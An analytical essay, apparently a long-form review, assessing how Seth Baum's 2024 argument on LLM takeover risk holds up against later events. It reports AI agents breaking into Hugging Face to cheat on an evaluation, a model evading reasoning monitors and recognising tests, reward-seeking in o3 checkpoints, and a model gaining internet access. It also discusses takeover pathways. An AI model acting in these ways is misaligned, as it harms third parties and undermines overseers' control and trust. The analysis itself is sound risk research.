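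Baum summed up the outlook in a graph of takeover risk against model size. The curve starts low, rises, and then levels off once making models larger no longer makes them more capable. If LLMs can't take over by then, they never will. He drew the curve by hand to show how imprecise it was, since nobody knows how steep the rise is or where it ends. Size is a debatable choice for the horizontal axis because, as Baum's own remarks about better algorithms suggest, a model can become more dangerous without becoming larger. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, think GPT-5's leap in planning probably came from training it specifically on problems that require reasoning.

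Baum thought the risk would probably stay low, because current models were limited and deep learning seemed to have fundamental flaws. But he told readers not to rely heavily on any one expert, himself included, and thought the scaling hypothesis deserved "some nontrivial probability" of being right.

### LLMs as parts of larger systems

If LLMs did contribute to a takeover, Baum thought their main role might be as components of a broader AI system. He cited existing systems as examples. Meta had combined a language model with planning and learning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. The language model handled the negotiation, and the other algorithms made up for its weakness in strategy. Other researchers had connected LLMs to chemistry software or used them to pass tasks to a library of specialised AI models.

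The reasoning follows from the list of capabilities. If takeover requires both persuasion and planning, a model that persuades well but plans badly lacks a necessary capability, but adding a planner could fix that without any advance in language models. The sceptics' experiments gave this some support. Valmeekam and colleagues passed GPT-4's faulty plans to conventional planning software, which repaired them fairly easily and with less searching than it needed to plan from scratch. Kambhampati recommended this kind of pairing as a way to get reliable plans.

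However, these planners worked from a complete and correct description of a small artificial world. Nobody has such a description of an economy or an army, so success with blocks or board games does not easily carry over to taking control of the world. Baum left open how much an LLM would matter in a dangerous combination and called for detailed research on such systems. He suggested studying rapid and gradual takeover separately, and thought research on gradual takeover should consider how people might use many kinds of AI to automate the economy.

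### Warning signs and airstrikes

Baum based his advice on the difference between current and future models. He thought regulators of current LLMs could concentrate on other problems. For later systems, he recommended policies that would work reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures and, above all, monitoring for warning signs such as a significant rise in any of the takeover capabilities, certain milestones in deep learning, and attempts by AI systems to acquire power. If these appeared, governments or developers might have to halt further research and development until they had dealt with the danger. They would have to act before a takeover, because governance might be impossible afterwards.

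He also favoured measures that would be useful even if takeover never became a serious threat. For example, competent oversight bodies in governments and AI companies could help with bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe. He recommended that researchers do more work on what takeover requires, but warned against using surveys to fill gaps in knowledge because he doubted that anyone is an expert on such questions. This is consistent with his use of Cremer's study, which he cited to show that researchers disagree, not to determine who is right.

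Baum advised against extreme measures, at least for now. Yudkowsky wanted to back his moratorium with military force, including a willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Baum replied that some leading AI countries, such as China and the United States, have nuclear weapons, so enforcing the moratorium could start a nuclear war, which would itself be a global catastrophe.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a moratorium would lower the probability of takeover catastrophe by one in a thousand and raise the probability of nuclear war by one in five hundred. The moratorium would then do more harm than good unless takeover were more than twice as bad as nuclear war. It might be, if takeover killed everyone and nuclear war left survivors. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations would think the moratorium lowers the probability of takeover far more, and could support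 it by the same reasoning. Baum admitted that the tradeoff is difficult to resolve. He opposed taking such a risk to stop models that seemed nowhere near takeover, or successors only slightly better than them.

Defenders of a moratorium can answer that waiting for signs may leave too little time. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the fear that an AI system will help build far more powerful versions of itself before people understand what is happening. Baum's own reasons for caution strengthen this reply. If larger models bring surprises, the first clear sign may come from a system that is already dangerous, and if models can hide their abilities, there may be no clear sign at all. Even a timely warning helps only if governments and rival companies can agree to stop quickly. Baum also did not specify how large a change should trigger a halt.

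The objection applies most strongly to a rapid takeover. A gradual one might produce visible signs for years, but each year companies would depend more on the systems and find it more expensive to switch them off. Monitoring a gradual takeover would help only if someone had decided in advance how much dependence was too much.

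## How has the assessment fared since 2024?

Baum's paper has received little published discussion, and nobody appears to have published a rebuttal. Newer AI systems challenge his assessment more than that discussion has, because he based his low estimate of the risk on specific weaknesses in LLMs, several of which have since shrunk or disappeared.

### Baum's later views

Baum has mostly kept to his position. Baum (2026) writes on his website that his analysis finds an imminent takeover unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". He also writes that LLMs "fell short across all seven" characteristics. This goes further than the 2024 paper, in which he found shortfalls in the six capabilities but left open whether a capable LLM would have dangerous goals.

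The site lists three later commentaries. In "Parsing AI risk in early 2025", Baum noted how sharply experts disagreed and explained his own scepticism by the "bags of heuristics" theory. On this theory, an LLM has a huge collection of narrow rules of thumb instead of a coherent internal model of a subject. Each rule is useful for some inputs, and together they usually produce a good answer. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something like this inside language models doing sums. The models relied on many separate components rather than a general procedure such as carrying digits. Each component responded to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and pushed the model towards answers that fit.

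If LLMs work this way in general, they should do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. Taking over the world would be a very unfamiliar problem. But the theory sets no obvious limit on how much a large enough bag can cover. It also doesn't easily explain how AI systems are now solving problems that nobody had solved before.

Baum's "AI risk and strategy, early 2026" describes mixed progress over the previous year and proposes a strategy suited to difficult American politics. His "Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance", from July 2026, discusses recent cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. Baum has also come to think that experts like him have cut ordinary citizens out of policy by taking technical analysis straight to officials. He now wants to help citizens organise, and cites public opposition to data centres as an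 example of organising that already affects AI companies.

### Are LLMs doing the research? (C1)

Baum said in 2024 that he would be much more concerned if LLMs were doing most of the research at the frontier of their own development. They now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Research also requires deciding which experiments to run and judging which results matter. It is hard to tell from outside the laboratories whether LLMs now do most of the research.

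C1 has nonetheless moved a long way since 2022, when researchers had models practise on maths problems and programming puzzles. People still decide what to train, and they pay for the computing power. The rapid pathway requires a further step, in which a model improves itself against its developers' wishes.

### From hacking tool to hacker (C4 and C2)

Baum's marker for hacking was large language models moving from helping human hackers to acting alone. On 11 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model during an internal evaluation.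 The agents were trying to cheat on that evaluation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Outwits Its Guardrails*, and they also attacked four other publicly available services. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

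This seems to meet Baum's marker, with the qualification that people had asked the agents to hack, though not to attack Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

One successful attack is also weak evidence of reliability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, had concluded that AI could not yet run reliable cyberattacks from start to finish without humans, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Models have since improved quickly in controlled tests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level tasks, according to UK AI Security Institute figures reported in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. It was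 also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack ending in control of an entire network, though only in some runs.

The break-in matters even more for strategizing, the weakness Baum relied on most. GPT-4 had trouble stacking five coloured blocks. Three years later, AI agents carried out an entire attack on a defended target without anyone planning it for them. But their goal was much more immediate than the distant goals in Baum's definition, since they were trying to cheat on a test they were already taking. Hugging Face also detected them.

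Newer models may also be harder to assess. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, records more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Earlier models were unlikely to be hiding their abilities because they planned poorly, but that argument is weaker for a model that plans well and can often recognise a test.

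### Persuasion (C3)

Social manipulation was already one of the LLMs' stronger areas in 2024, and there is now much better evidence of this ability than a murder mystery game. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 LLMs. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less.

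The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Baum had listed invented facts among the limitations that might hold LLMs back. In this study, false claims did not prevent persuasion, at least within a single conversation. They might be more of an obstacle in a longer deception, because the target would have time to check them.

These experiments measured changes in people's stated opinions on issues the researchers chose. Getting an institution to hand over money, access or authority is much harder. The evidence therefore shows stronger persuasion, but not that an LLM can build and keep the human support a takeover might need.

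### Discoveries and revenue (C5 and C6)

When Baum wrote, strong scientific work largely required a specialised model, but it no longer does. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right.

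AI's ability to lead research outside theoretical work is less clear. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had worked on similar unpublished research in Copenhagen, suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Baum's C5 also concerns technologies that an AI system could use against people. Developing a weapon requires materials, equipment and physical trials in addition to the reasoning and checking needed for a calculation.

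Baum described LLM business models as tenuous, but AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than expected. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that they reached $100 billion by July. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions an approaching share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

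This revenue shows that customers find LLMs worth paying for, which the gradual pathway requires. The pathway also requires customers to become unable to do without LLMs, and revenue is poor evidence of that because a firm can spend heavily on software it could still replace. The revenue is also not profit, and it belongs to the companies rather than to their models.

### The text that was supposed to run out

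Baum expected limits partly because Villalobos and colleagues had projected in 2022 that high-quality training text would run out by 2026. By the time his paper appeared, they had revised that projection. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (June 2024), they estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

A shortage of text has not stopped progress. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. This is partly because developers came to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method requires tasks and graders more than new human writing.

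### What do the models want? (C7)

Baum worried that models trained on text written by other models might drift away from human values. Reinforcement learning may cause a different kind of drift. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

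The experiment gives some support to the weakest step in the token-factory scenario, the assumption that a model comes to pursue whatever its training rewards, although the reward here was a grader's approval rather than accurate prediction. The Hugging Face agents also behaved roughly as one might expect of reward-seeking models when they broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test.

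Neither case is evidence that a model wanted to control the world, and these versions of o3 lacked the safety training that companies give the models they release. A strong desire for a good score might lead a very capable system to seize whatever determines the score, but this argument is still theoretical. Even so, the evidence on C7 has become more worrying since 2024, and Baum's later statement that LLMs fell short on all seven characteristics is hard to support for C7.

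### A moved marker and a possible takeover

Most of Baum's markers have moved in the direction he told people to watch for. This does not prove that takeover is possible, because nobody yet knows what level of each capability it requires. After the break-in, people remained in control in Baum's sense, since Hugging Face and OpenAI still ran their own companies and OpenAI could still stop its models.

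The evidence undermines Baum's argument for a low P_T, which relied on models failing simple planning tasks and needing people to direct their hacking. Someone who still thinks P_T is low needs other reasons, such as the difficulty of acquiring physical resources or of keeping a plan secret for months.

Some people who have studied the problem for years have become much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay was one of Baum's sources for the gradual pathway, said in September 2026 that he sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, go further in *The Problem* (2024). They predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

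The computer scientist Cal Newport reads the same events differently. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he treats the Hugging Face attack as a good example of the harm to expect from LLMs, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", which he considers serious and avoidable. Dean Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House, told 80,000 Hours that he disputes overnight takeover scenarios because society takes a long time to adopt technology and replace equipment. This is a fair objection to the rapid pathway, though a system that breaks into existing equipment would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The objection hardly applies to the gradual pathway, which consists of slow adoption.

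Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to how people state the risk. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and argues that "AI" is far too vague to serve as the hazard. Baum's seven characteristics partly answer this objection by specifying what a dangerous system would be able to do. Baum addresses vulnerability less fully, since his equation has no separate term for society's defences.

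That omission could matter a great deal. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the essay, the chance of takeover falls from about 45% to about 7% if governments and companies make a determined effort to prevent it. Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of this effect. The figures are guesses, but they show how two people could agree about a model's capabilities and still disagree widely about the risk.

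Experts were divided before the events of 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

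Developers have acted on part of Baum's advice. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for the quick release of a model that had just broken into Hugging Face.
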